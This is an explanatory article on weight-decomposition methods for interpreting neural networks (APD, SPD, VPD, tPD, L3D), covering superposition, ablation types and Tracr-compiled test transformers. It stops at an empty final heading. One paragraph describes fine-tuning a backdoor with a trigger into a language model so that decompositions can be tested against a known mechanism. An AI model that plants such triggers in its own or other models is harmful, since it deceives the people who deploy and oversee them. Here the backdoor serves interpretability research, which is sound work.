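# Transformers with implanted circuits as tests of weight decomposition

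## Why weight decompositions need networks with a known mechanism

Weight decomposition, also called parameter decomposition, is a family of methods for writing a trained neural network's weights as a sum of parts. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what the network computes. Ideally, each part carries out one piece of the computation, called a *mechanism*, and processing any given input requires only a few of the parts. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the calculations inside it.

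Weight decompositions are hard to check. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes splitting a small language model of 67 million weights into roughly 10,000 pieces. Nobody designed the program that model runs, so there is no known answer to compare the pieces with. One way around this is to decompose networks in which someone has deliberately implanted a mechanism, or whose task is so constrained that a person can hope to deduce the mechanism. Researchers can then test whether the decomposition recovers it.

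### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every token position has one running vector, and researchers call the running vectors together the *residual stream*. Layers add to the residual stream and do not overwrite it. Writing h for the stream, and leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give one layer as two additions:

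h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The final residual stream is the sum of the starting vectors and what each layer added, so it makes sense to ask what a single part of the network contributed.

The first addition comes from attention, which moves information between positions. An attention layer has several *heads*, each with four weight matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K determine where a head takes information from. The head multiplies the vector at one position by W_Q and the vectors at the other positions by W_K, then rescales the dot products and turns them into attention weights that add up to 1. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O determine what the head moves. The query and key matrices affect the head only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K, and the value and output matrices only through W_O W_V. For example, doubling every entry of W_Q and halving every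 entry of W_K leaves the head's behavior unchanged. Knowing exactly what a head does therefore doesn't fully determine its individual weights, which matters when judging whether a decomposition is correct.

The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's *neurons*.

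A *circuit* is the subset of these parts, with the connections between them, that computes a given behaviour. For example, a model may have to complete a sentence that mentions two people and repeats one of their names, where the next word should be the other name. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified circuit for this task with three heads in a row. The first detects the repeated name, the second passes this information on, and the third raises the score of every name except the repeated one.

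### Superposition

Most neurons and heads do more than one job. One reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents or computes more features than it has dimensions or neurons, so the features have to share them.

The smallest standard example has five input features and only two dimensions to represent them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a test case. The network maps five numbers to two with a 2-by-5 matrix W, then tries to recover them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Inputs are sparse, meaning that few of the five numbers are nonzero at once. After training on such data, the network often arranges the columns of W as a regular pentagon in the plane. If the columns have length 1 and only the first feature is on, with value 1, the five outputs before the bias and ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative ones to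 zero, and a bias of about −0.31 removes the two 0.31s. The bias also lowers the correct output, but longer columns can make up for that. The network can fit five features into two dimensions because it can remove this interference, provided the features rarely occur together.

Braun and colleagues reason that an input with only feature c switched on uses only column c of W. The natural decomposition of W is then five matrices, each holding one column of W and zeros elsewhere. They add up to W, and each has rank one, meaning that it reads one direction and writes one direction. Ordinary matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition cannot produce these five matrices, because they give at most two parts for a matrix with two rows. A decomposition that handles superposition needs to allow more parts than the matrix has dimensions.

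### Splitting activations and splitting weights

Much recent interpretability work splits up *activations*, the vectors that a network produces while it runs. Suppose a language model completes "The sky is" with "blue". A researcher might collect residual-stream vectors from a lot of text and look for directions that correspond to concepts, say one for the sky and one for the colour blue. This helps explain what information is present at each point, but not which weights turned the sky direction into the blue one.

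Braun and colleagues use the same sentence to explain the alternative. They treat whatever connects the sky with blue, which may be spread across many neurons in several layers, as a single vector in the space of all the weights. Removing that vector should spoil the answer when the prompt is about the sky but change nothing when the prompt is about train timetables. Weight decomposition methods search for parts that behave like this and predict which parts each input needs.

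### Why good reconstruction is not enough

A decomposition can misrepresent a network's mechanism even when its parts together reproduce the network's outputs almost perfectly and each part has a sensible human description. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of this failure.

Olah started from a layer that computes the absolute value of each input number with two neurons, using |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). He then trained a *transcoder* on it, a simpler substitute that learns to predict a layer's output using few active features at a time. By default the transcoder recovered the two-neuron pieces almost exactly. Olah then made one particular input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for about 5% of the data. The transcoder now developed a feature that switches on for that input and produces all three ones, because the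 training objective penalizes every active feature and one feature incurs a smaller penalty than three. The original layer treats that input like any other, so the new feature is easy to interpret but describes something the layer does not do.

Olah presents this as a preliminary note, and the network is tiny, but the same kind of failure has occurred with a related tool. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a network that computes a logical function in several steps. It reports that a cross-layer transcoder could replace this chain with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still match the network's outputs.

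A defender of weight decomposition has a fair reply. Transcoders put new machinery in place of the old, whereas the parts of a weight decomposition have to add up to the network's own weights. Braun and colleagues point out that this is a stricter demand than matching behaviour, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. It rules out a lot. It does not come close to picking out one answer, though, as even a 2-by-2 matrix shows. The matrix that leaves two numbers unchanged has at least these two splits into rank-one parts:

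| Split | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| By coordinate | copies the first number into the first place | copies the second number into the second place |
| By sum and difference | writes half the sum of the numbers into both places | writes half their difference into the first place and its negative into the second |

Both splits add up exactly to the same matrix, but the number of parts each needs per input depends on the data. If only one of the two numbers is ever nonzero, the first split needs one part and the second needs both. If the two numbers are always equal or always opposite, the first split needs both parts and the second needs one.

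The methods therefore add further requirements. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the paper behind the 10,000 pieces, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for simple parts that add up to the weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. They also require that the unneeded parts can be removed in any combination without harm. They consider parts that meet all of these requirements strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms. This is reasonable, and the last requirement in particular would rule out many shortcuts. But the same requirements make up the training objective, so a good score on them shows that the optimisation worked and leaves open whether they single out the mechanism the network uses. Braun and colleagues had a version of this problem with their own method. In some cases they also had to train the parts to match the network's hidden activations,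 because matching outputs alone could lead to solutions that compute the same thing differently.

One can sometimes work out the correct decomposition of a network from its task, but this is risky because networks can reach the same accuracy on the same task with different internals. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one step at a time) to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units in each network that carries the odd-or-even information. They counted a set as sufficient if swapping in its activations from another input changed the answer accordingly more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

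*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows experimentally that several circuits can reproduce a single network's behaviour, and that several algorithms can align with its internal states. The experiments did not test weight decompositions, which work under tighter constraints, but they make it less obvious that an ordinary network has one true decomposition into mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that a reader must first accept, philosophically, that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

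### Three ways to remove a part

Most claims about mechanisms rest on *ablation*, in which researchers disable part of a network, using one of several methods, and check whether the output changes.

- An *interchange intervention*, or *resample ablation*, replaces the part's activation with the value it takes on another input.
- *Mean ablation* replaces it with its average over the data.
- *Zero ablation* replaces it with zero.

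A hypothetical network outputs the sum of two parts, A and B. Part A is 2 on half the inputs and 4 on the other half. Part B is always 5. When A is 2, the network outputs 7.

| What happens to the part | Output after ablating A | Output after ablating B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Interchange (from an input where A is 4) | 9 | 7 |
| Mean | 8 | 7 |
| Zero | 5 | 2 |

Part B looks irrelevant under the first two ablations and very important under the third. Part A matters under all three, but only when the network outputs the exact sum. If the network instead outputs only whether the sum exceeds 8.5, the correct answer on this input is no. The interchange intervention changes it to yes, while mean and zero ablation leave it at no. A researcher who used only mean and zero ablation here would conclude that A does nothing.

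Real networks show both patterns. InterpBench, built by Gupta and colleagues, is a collection of small transformers, each trained to contain a chosen circuit. In one, interchange interventions on the circuit's parts changed every output, mean ablation changed 22%, and zero ablation changed none. In another, the parts outside the circuit had no effect under interchange or mean ablation, but zeroing the median part changed 75% of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such results may mean the circuits are not entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

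This disagreement matters in practice for weight decomposition. These methods test a part by scaling its weights down towards zero, so their measurements are closest to zero ablation. If an experimenter has established a circuit by interchange interventions, a part like B counts as outside it. A decomposition method may well report that every input needs B, which would be correct by the method's own test. Before calling that report a mistake, experimenters have to check which kind of ablation was used to establish the circuit.

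### How a mechanism can be known, and how well

The most direct way to know a network's mechanism is to write it into the weights. Tracr compiles short programs into working transformers, so both the algorithm and its place in the weights are known. But the resulting transformers look little like trained networks. Gupta and colleagues observe that most of the weights and activations in a Tracr transformer are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. Tracr transformers therefore don't test weight decomposition on superposition, the difficulty it is supposed to overcome.

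InterpBench gives up some certainty about the mechanism to get more natural networks. Its transformers learn by gradient descent, with a training objective that penalises internal behaviour that departs from the chosen circuit. The distribution of their weights is close to that of normally trained networks. The experimenter knows which heads and MLPs take part and what each should output, but training determines how the weights inside a head produce that output. Gupta and colleagues say these networks also have too few features to show superposition, because each model contains only one small circuit.

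A third option is to train a small network freely and infer the mechanism from the task, as Braun and colleagues do with their five features in two dimensions. The network has superposition, and nobody has interfered with its training. But the "ground truth" then rests on an argument from the task, and Braun and colleagues call their five matrices only "reasonable candidates". The parity networks are a reason to be cautious about such arguments.

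Lastly, an experimenter can add a *backdoor* to an existing language model by fine-tuning it (training it a little further) until a specific trigger in the prompt produces a specific response. The resulting network is as realistic as the original model. The trigger and response are known, and subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the exact change. But the mechanism can differ from this change, because the backdoor may rely on computations the model had already learned, and some weights may have changed for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

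Certainty about the mechanism generally falls as a network more closely resembles an ordinary one, although the small inferred cases fit this pattern badly because they are neither fully certain nor very lifelike. Outside the compiled networks, one can expect at most *partial ground truth*, meaning reliable knowledge of some facts about a mechanism, such as which heads take part, but not of every weight that implements it. This limits what a test can decide. If an experimenter knows that a behaviour depends on one particular head and no other, then a decomposition that places all the needed parts in a different head has failed. But if one decomposition divides the right head into three parts and another into five, the experimenter has no grounds for preferring either.

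## How the methods split weights into components

Four weight decomposition methods build on one another: attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, 2025), stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, 2025), adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, 2026) and targeted parameter decomposition (tPD, 2026). Each leaves the trained network unchanged and trains a second set of numbers, the parts, for the aims described earlier: *faithfulness* (the parts add up to the weights), *minimality* (few parts per input) and *simplicity*.

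These aims make sense only if a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs and the weights of its mechanisms simply add together. Braun and colleagues call the second condition the *assumption of parameter linearity*. Current theories of computation in superposition satisfy it, and it held approximately in the toy networks Braun and colleagues decomposed, but they regard it as an open empirical question for larger networks.

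### APD: parts as large as the network

APD treats all the network's weights as one long list θ\* and looks for C components, P₁ to P_C, each a list of the same length. Each component has an entry for every weight in every layer, so it can span several layers. Training penalises the squared difference between θ\* and the sum of the components. APD and SPD both leave biases out of the split and treat them as one extra component that is always on.

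To find out which parts an input x needs, APD estimates how much the outputs would change without each one:

A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σ_o ( Σ_w (∂f_o/∂w) · P_c,w )² ]

Here f_o is one of the network's d outputs, w runs over all the weights, and P_c,w is the share of weight w that belongs to part c. The gradient ∂f_o/∂w is the rate at which the output changes with the weight. Multiplying it by P_c,w and summing over the weights gives a linear estimate of how much the output would change if part c were removed. The formula then averages the squared estimates over the outputs and takes the square root.

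APD keeps the k parts with the highest scores, runs the network with only their sum as its weights, and penalises any difference from the original output. In practice it selects the highest scores across a batch of inputs, so one input can use more parts than another.

The natural measure of a part's complexity is the total rank of its matrices, but rank changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. APD instead uses a penalty based on singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. The penalty is the sum of |λ|^p over a part's singular values λ, with p between 0 and 1, which is the p-th power of the *Schatten quasi-norm*. With p = ½, the penalty is about 1.41 for a matrix with singular values 2 and 0, and 2 for a matrix with singular values 1 and 1, so it favours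 low rank even when the singular values have the same total.

APD has serious practical problems. Every part takes up as much memory as the network. The result depends heavily on k, and for a realistic network nobody knows in advance how many parts an input should need. The gradient scores can also be badly wrong. If an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one position, small changes to its weights have little effect, so the gradient is close to zero, even though removing the relevant part entirely might shift the attention to another position. The simplicity penalty also shrinks the parts, which works against the requirement that they add up to the original weights.

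### SPD: rank-one pieces and random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced most of this machinery. SPD splits each weight matrix W^l separately into rank-one pieces called *subcomponents*:

W^l ≈ Σ_c U_c^l (V_c^l)ᵀ

Each subcomponent reads the direction V_c from the incoming activations and writes the direction U_c. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, an APD part stores a million numbers, while a subcomponent stores 2,000. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, as superposition requires. Because every subcomponent has rank one and belongs to a single matrix, SPD needs no separate simplicity penalty.

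SPD also drops the gradient scores and the fixed k. In their place, each subcomponent has a *causal importance* g on each input, a number from 0 to 1. If g is 0, one can scale the subcomponent down by any amount, including to nothing, without changing the output. If g is 1, one can't scale it down at all. A value of 0.95 allows a reduction of up to five per cent. SPD checks these claims by multiplying every subcomponent by a random mask

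m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent. The mask can therefore land anywhere from g to 1. An important subcomponent stays nearly whole, and an unimportant one may keep all, some or almost none of its strength.

Training minimises three main losses:

L_faith = (1/N) Σ_l Σ_i,j ( W^l_ij − Σ_c U^l_ic V^l_cj )²

L_recon = (1/S) Σ_s D( f(x | W′⁽ˢ⁾), f(x | W) )

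L_min = Σ_l Σ_c | g^l_c(x) |^p

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | number of weights in the network |
| l; i, j; c | which matrix; which row and column of it; which subcomponent |
| W^l_ij | an original weight |
| U^l_ic V^l_cj | what subcomponent c contributes to that weight |
| f(x \| W) | the network's output on input x with weights W |
| W′⁽ˢ⁾ | the weights under the s-th random draw: each matrix becomes the sum of its masked subcomponents, Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ |
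| S | number of random draws per training step (one was enough in practice) |
| D | a measure of how far apart two outputs are, such as squared error |
| g^l_c(x) | causal importance of subcomponent c of matrix l on input x |
| p | a positive exponent |

The faithfulness loss L_faith makes the subcomponents add up to the weights. The stochastic reconstruction loss L_recon makes the masked network behave like the original. L_recon alone would be smallest if every importance were 1, because nothing would then be masked, so the minimality loss L_min pushes all importances towards 0. L_layer works like L_recon but masks only one matrix at a time, which makes training less noisy. The total loss is L_faith + β₁L_recon + β₂L_layer + β₃L_min, where the β's are adjustable coefficients.

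Splitting a needed subcomponent into two halves increases L_min, because the output then depends on both halves and L_min includes two importances of 1 instead of one. With some methods that penalise the size of activations, splitting can lower the penalty.

Measuring the importances exactly would take far too many runs of the network, so SPD trains a very small MLP for each subcomponent to predict them. The MLP's only input is the *inner activation*, the dot product of V_c with the activations entering the matrix. The predictions can be wrong, partly because the MLP has no information about whether later layers use the subcomponent's output. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that SPD may therefore mark subcomponents as important when the network could do without them. VPD's importance function is larger and takes in activations from all layers.

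The weight β₃ still needs tuning. If it is too small, an input appears to need many subcomponents, and if it is too large, importances drop well below 1 and reconstruction gets worse. One way to set it, suggested in the SPD paper, is to insert a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, into a language model and choose settings under which SPD recovers it. This is sensible for calibration, but recovering a mechanism that was used to tune the method is not independent evidence that the method works.

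### A two-by-two example

Suppose a network consists of a single matrix W, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and outputs Wx. One way to split it is

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ, with V₁ = (1, 0), U₁ = (2, 1), V₂ = (0, 1), U₂ = (1, 3)

Subcomponent 1 reads the first input number and subcomponent 2 reads the second. On the input x = (1, 0), the network outputs (2, 1).

| | Subcomponent 1 | Subcomponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
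| Inner activation V·x | 1 | 0 |
| Causal importance g | 1 | 0 |
| Random number r | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Mask m = g + (1 − g)r | 1 | 0.3 |
| Contribution to the output | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

The masked matrix W′ has rows (2, 0.3) and (1, 0.9), which is quite different from W, but W′x is still (2, 1). The reconstruction loss is zero for every possible draw, because subcomponent 2 contributes nothing on this input no matter how the mask scales it.

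Now suppose the predicted importance of subcomponent 1 were only 0.5. With the same r, its mask would be 0.8 and the output (1.6, 0.8), for a squared error of 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2. Averaged over all values of r, the squared error for an importance of g is 5(1 − g)²/3. If L_min has exponent 1 and weight 0.1, training on this input minimises 5(1 − g)²/3 + 0.1g, which is smallest at g = 0.97. A learned importance slightly below 1 is therefore normal. It does little harm, because an importance of 0.97 lets the mask reduce the subcomponent by at most 3%.

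As with the identity matrix earlier, the split SPD finds depends on the data. On the input (1, 0), a split by sum and difference would contribute (1.5, 2) and (0.5, −1), so it would need both pieces, roughly doubling the minimality loss. If the two numbers are never both nonzero, SPD should therefore find the split by coordinate.

### Why removal in any combination matters

Random masks are a much stricter test than removing all the unneeded parts at once and checking that the output stays the same. For example, a hypothetical network's output on some input might be 2 + A + B, where part A contributes 5 and part B contributes −5. Removing both parts leaves the output at 2, but a mask that removes only A changes it to −3.

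| What remains of A and B | Output |
|---|---|
| All of both | 2 |
| Neither | 2 |
| A only | 7 |
| B only | −3 |
| Half of A, all of B | −0.5 |

Removing everything at once makes both parts look unneeded. If the output must instead stay the same under every combination of removals, both parts count as needed, because removing either one while keeping the other changes the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that could exploit the weaker test by working as a lookup table. For every training input, it has a made-up set of weights that gives the right output on that input and has nothing to do with the original network. One last part equals the original weights minus all the made-up ones, so the parts add up exactly to the original weights. Each training input needs only one part, and removing all the others at once leaves the output intact. The decomposition therefore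 passes the test without explaining how the network works. It fails if some of the supposedly unneeded parts stay in, because the other made-up weights then interfere with the right ones.

The stricter condition also allows explanations of different inputs to be combined. If one set of parts accounts for one input and another set accounts for a second, the two sets together must still give the right output on both. Without this requirement, explaining each input separately would do little to explain how the whole network works.

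Braun and colleagues had already stated the stricter condition for APD, covering both partial and full removal. But APD's training runs the network only with the selected parts and relies on gradient scores for everything else. SPD was the first of these methods to train against the condition directly, by sampling removals. Sampling is limited because even twenty unneeded parts can be kept or removed in over a million combinations, before counting partial removals.

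### VPD: searching for the worst mask

Random masks rarely produce the worst combination of removed parts. For example, if 50 unneeded parts each add 0.1 to the output and another 50 each subtract 0.1, their contributions mostly cancel under random masks, and the output typically moves by about 0.3. Removing only the 50 positive parts would move the output by 5, but this would barely affect SPD's loss.

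VPD, the method that split the small language model into 10,000 pieces, adds a search for such cases. For each input, it adjusts a set of masks by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible, keeping each mask between g and 1. Training then reduces the resulting error. VPD also keeps SPD's random masks, so it has two reconstruction losses.

It also accounts for whatever the subcomponents leave over. For each matrix, VPD defines a residual

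Δ^l = W^l − Σ_c U_c^l (V_c^l)ᵀ

so that subcomponents and residual add up to the matrix exactly. The residual always has importance 0. The search may remove it at any time, which means the subcomponents have to manage without it, and a small extra penalty keeps it close to zero.

The last main change concerns simplicity. A rank-one subcomponent can still do more than one job. If two unrelated mechanisms read directions v₁ and v₂ but write the same direction u, their sum is u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which also has rank one. As long as no input uses both mechanisms, SPD's minimality loss is the same whether they are merged or separate. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report signs of such merging. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the inner activation was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

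VPD therefore adds a loss that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use. Up to a constant factor, a subcomponent with importance 1 on n inputs in a batch and 0 on the rest adds n·log₂(1 + n) to this loss. A merged subcomponent needed on 8 inputs adds 8·log₂9, or about 25.4. Two separate subcomponents, each needed on 4 inputs, together add 2·4·log₂5, or about 18.6, so splitting lowers this loss. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident this is the best way to measure simplicity.

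The right strength for the search for bad masks is also unsettled. In superposition, circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little interference to the output, and a strong enough search can combine many of these small effects into a large error. A method required to be robust to such errors would have to treat almost everything as important. The VPD paper proposes the practical standard of robustness to the removals that researchers are likely to carry out, but doesn't quantify it. Its own language-model decomposition is moderately robust to 20 steps of search but fails by 160.

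### tPD: decomposing only what chosen inputs use

A full decomposition takes a lot of compute, and a researcher may care about only one behaviour. Running SPD or VPD on just the inputs that show the behaviour would take less, but those inputs don't constrain the subcomponents enough. Suppose the only input in the two-by-two example is (1, 0). A subcomponent that writes (2, 1) and reads (1, 0) gives the right output, but so does one that writes (2, 1) and reads (1, 7), because the 7 is multiplied by zero. Other subcomponents can cancel the excess so that the sum is still W, and the error would not show up on this data.

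Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, solve this by training on two streams of data. *Target* inputs are the ones to explain, and *non-target* inputs come from the network's ordinary training data. Each matrix becomes

W′ = Σ_c m_c U_c V_cᵀ + m_Δ ( W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ )

The bracket is again the residual Δ, but here it may be large and of full rank. On target inputs, a search chooses all the masks, including m_Δ, to damage the output as much as possible, so the subcomponents alone have to produce the output. On non-target inputs, m_Δ stays at 1 and only the subcomponents get random masks. The minimality loss penalizes importances on both kinds of input, while the residual carries no penalty. Any mechanism that the target inputs never use therefore ends up in the residual.

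The two streams remove the ambiguity in the example. Let (1, 0) be the target and (0, 1) a non-target input, on which the network outputs (1, 3). If the subcomponent reads (1, 7), it contributes (14, 7) on the non-target input and the residual contributes (−13, −4). The output is then right only when the subcomponent is fully on, so its importance must be 1 even though the input is not a target. If the subcomponent reads (1, 0), it contributes nothing on the non-target input and its importance there can be 0, so minimality favours this reading, which is the correct one.

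A targeted decomposition may not match a full one. If a mechanism has rank above one, tPD recovers only the part that the target inputs pass through. If two subcomponents of the same matrix always act together in fixed proportion on the target data, tPD may merge them. Vigouroux and Sharkey advise choosing target data that separate the pieces of interest, which is not easy without already knowing the mechanism.

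All of these methods handle redundancy poorly. Suppose that the output is 1 whenever at least one of two mechanisms is on, and both are on. The importances (1, 0) and (0, 1) both pass every test, because reducing one mechanism changes nothing while the other is held on. Minimality rules out (1, 1), so the decomposition marks one mechanism as needed and the other as unneeded, although the network runs both. In a small network that Vigouroux and Sharkey trained so that either of two attention layers could do the job alone, tPD missed many of the attention subcomponents. The problem may be worse in tPD than in the full methods, because in tPD the spare mechanism becomes part of the residual. An importance of 0 therefore means that the output doesn't depend on a part as long as the important parts stay in place, but the part can still be active.

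### L3D: decomposing gradients

Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), described in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025), is a related method that splits up gradients instead of weights. It measures the distance between the network's output on one input and a reference output, which is the network's output on another randomly chosen input. The gradient of this distance with respect to all the weights shows which small weight changes would move the output towards the reference or away from it. L3D then learns a set of low-rank directions in weight space such that a few of them are enough to approximately rebuild the gradient for any such pair. One matrix converts the gradient into a score for each direction, a top-k step keeps the largest scores across the batch, and another matrix converts them back into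 a gradient. Training minimises the norm of the reconstruction error relative to the norm of the gradient. The directions need not add up to the network's weights, and their signs are arbitrary. An L3D direction thus identifies weight changes to which certain inputs are sensitive, not a share of the weights that one could remove. Chrisman and colleagues note that switching off a computation by moving along a direction is not straightforward in more complex networks.

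### From subcomponents to mechanisms

A subcomponent is often too small to be a mechanism. For example, a rank-two identity matrix needs two subcomponents. Inputs that use one generally use the other, and infinitely many pairs of rank-one matrices add up to the same identity, so the individual subcomponents are arbitrary and only their sum is meaningful. SPD and VPD therefore group subcomponents into *components*. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues did this informally by looking at which subcomponents were important on the same inputs, which was easy because they had a good idea of what the networks were doing.

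VPD has an explicit clustering algorithm based on description length, an idea that goes back to APD. Braun and colleagues imagine listing the active components for each input. With C components, naming one takes log₂C bits, and describing its activity takes a further α bits for every unit of rank. The cost for an input is then

Σ over active components of ( log₂C + α · rank )

Two rank-one pieces cost 2 log₂C + 2α when they are separate and both active. As one component of rank two they cost log₂C + 2α, because one name is enough. But the merged component also costs the full log₂C + 2α on inputs that need only one of the pieces, where a separate piece would have cost log₂C + α. If b inputs need both pieces and s inputs need exactly one, merging saves bits when

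b · log₂C > s · α

If we ignore the slight fall in C after a merger, then with 1,024 components and α = 5, merging is worthwhile once b is more than half of s. If α is 0, all the components merge into one, which is the network itself. If α is very large, every component stays at rank one. The boundaries between mechanisms therefore depend partly on α, which the researcher chooses, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune it carefully for VPD.

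Another drawback of clustering after training is that the masks scale every subcomponent separately during training, even those that are later grouped together. The parts A and B that contributed 5 and −5 both count as needed when each has its own mask. If they formed one component with one mask, they would cancel at every strength, and neither would be needed for that input. VPD can therefore be stricter than its own concept of a mechanism requires. It is unknown whether this causes much trouble in practice.

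The methods would accordingly give different answers to the question of what one mechanism is.

| Method | What counts as one mechanism |
|---|---|
| APD | One list of values for all the weights, of any rank and across any number of layers, that ranks among the top k on the inputs that use it |
| SPD | A group of rank-one subcomponents with high causal importance on the same inputs, where importance means that random scaling-down would change the output |
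| VPD | A similar group, found by the clustering algorithm, where importance must also hold up against a search for the most harmful masks |
| tPD | The part of such a group that the target inputs use, possibly merged with others that always accompany it on those inputs |
| L3D | A low-rank direction in the space of weights to which the outputs on some inputs are sensitive |

None of these units is an attention head or an MLP layer, the units in which researchers usually describe circuits. For a head whose attention pattern depends on its input, SPD or VPD should return at least four subcomponents, one for each of the head's matrices, and more if the head's use of any matrix has rank above one. A single subcomponent can also serve several heads, because a layer's heads usually share one large query matrix. VPD's clustering tends to put a head's subcomponents in separate clusters, because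 it compares importances only at the same token position, whereas a head's query acts at the position that receives information and its key acts at the position that supplies it.

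## Transformers compiled from written programs (Tracr)

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Compilation involves no training, so every number in the transformer has a known purpose. One can therefore work out by hand what a weight decomposition should return, although some parts of the answer remain open.

### RASP, the language of the programs

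Tracr compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A RASP variable, called a *sequence operation*, holds one value for each position in the input. Every program starts with two of them. On the input "hello", `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

An elementwise operation makes a new variable by changing each value separately, so 3 × `indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. To move information between positions, a program uses a *select-aggregate* operation. `select` compares two variables under some condition and produces a *selector*, a grid of zeros and ones that records which positions each position takes information from. `aggregate` then averages a variable over the selected positions. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, each of three positions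 has a limit and selects the positions whose index is below it:

| Position | Limit | Selected positions | Average of the values 10, 20, 30 over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

These operations roughly match the parts of a transformer. A sequence operation corresponds to the contents of the residual stream, an elementwise operation to an MLP, a selector to an attention pattern, and a select-aggregate operation to an attention head.

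The match is imperfect, so Tracr restricts the language a little. RASP lets a programmer join two selectors with "and" or "or", but Tracr rejects most such combinations because a real head compares only one set of queries with one set of keys. The programmer also has to label each variable as a category or a number, because the two need different encodings. Every input has to begin with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. Attention weights always add up to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. According to the documentation of DeepMind's *Tracr*, a plain softmax would treat a position that selects nothing as if it selected everything. In a compiled model, such a position attends to the BOS token instead.

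Despite the restrictions, Lindner and colleagues could compile programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, including sorting a list and checking whether parentheses balance.

### The frac_prevs program

Their main example is `frac_prevs`, which computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x, counting the current token. It has three lines:

| Line of the program | Purpose | Value on the input x, a, c, x |
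|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | marks each x | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | selects the current position and all earlier ones | a triangle of ones |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | averages the marks over the selected positions | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

Tracr compiles it in six steps.

1. *Build a graph.* Tracr records which operation depends on which. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, the selector depends on `indices`, and the output depends on both.
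2. *Infer the possible values.* The vocabulary and the input length are limited, so each variable has a finite set of values. Tracr finds a set that is sure to contain them all, sometimes with a few that never occur.
3. *Translate each operation separately.* Elementwise operations become MLPs and select-aggregate operations become attention heads. An MLP for categories works as a lookup table, while an MLP for numbers approximates the function piece by piece.
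4. *Assign the blocks to layers.* An operation has to come after everything it depends on, and attention layers have to alternate with MLP layers. Tracr uses rules of thumb here and sometimes produces more layers than necessary.
5. *Lay out the residual stream.* Each variable gets its own dimensions, which no other variable uses anywhere in the network. A category takes one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the matching dimension and 0 in the others. A number takes a single dimension.
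6. *Fill in the weight matrices.* Up to this point Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension has a name. It now merges blocks that run in parallel, splits each head into its query, key, value and output matrices, and adjusts their shapes to fit a standard transformer without layer normalisation.

The compiled `frac_prevs` model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: the tokens, the positions, and a dimension called `one` that always contains 1 and serves as a bias. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The program needs one MLP layer followed by one attention layer. But the architecture always starts with an attention layer and puts an MLP layer after each one, so the model has four layers, and the first and last do nothing.

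On the input x, a, c, x, the first attention layer leaves the residual stream unchanged. The first MLP writes a 1 into the `is_x` dimension at both x's. At each position, the second attention layer averages `is_x` over all positions up to and including that one, and writes the results, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, into the `frac_prevs` dimension. The last MLP changes nothing, and the output layer reads off the result.

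### Deriving the correct decomposition

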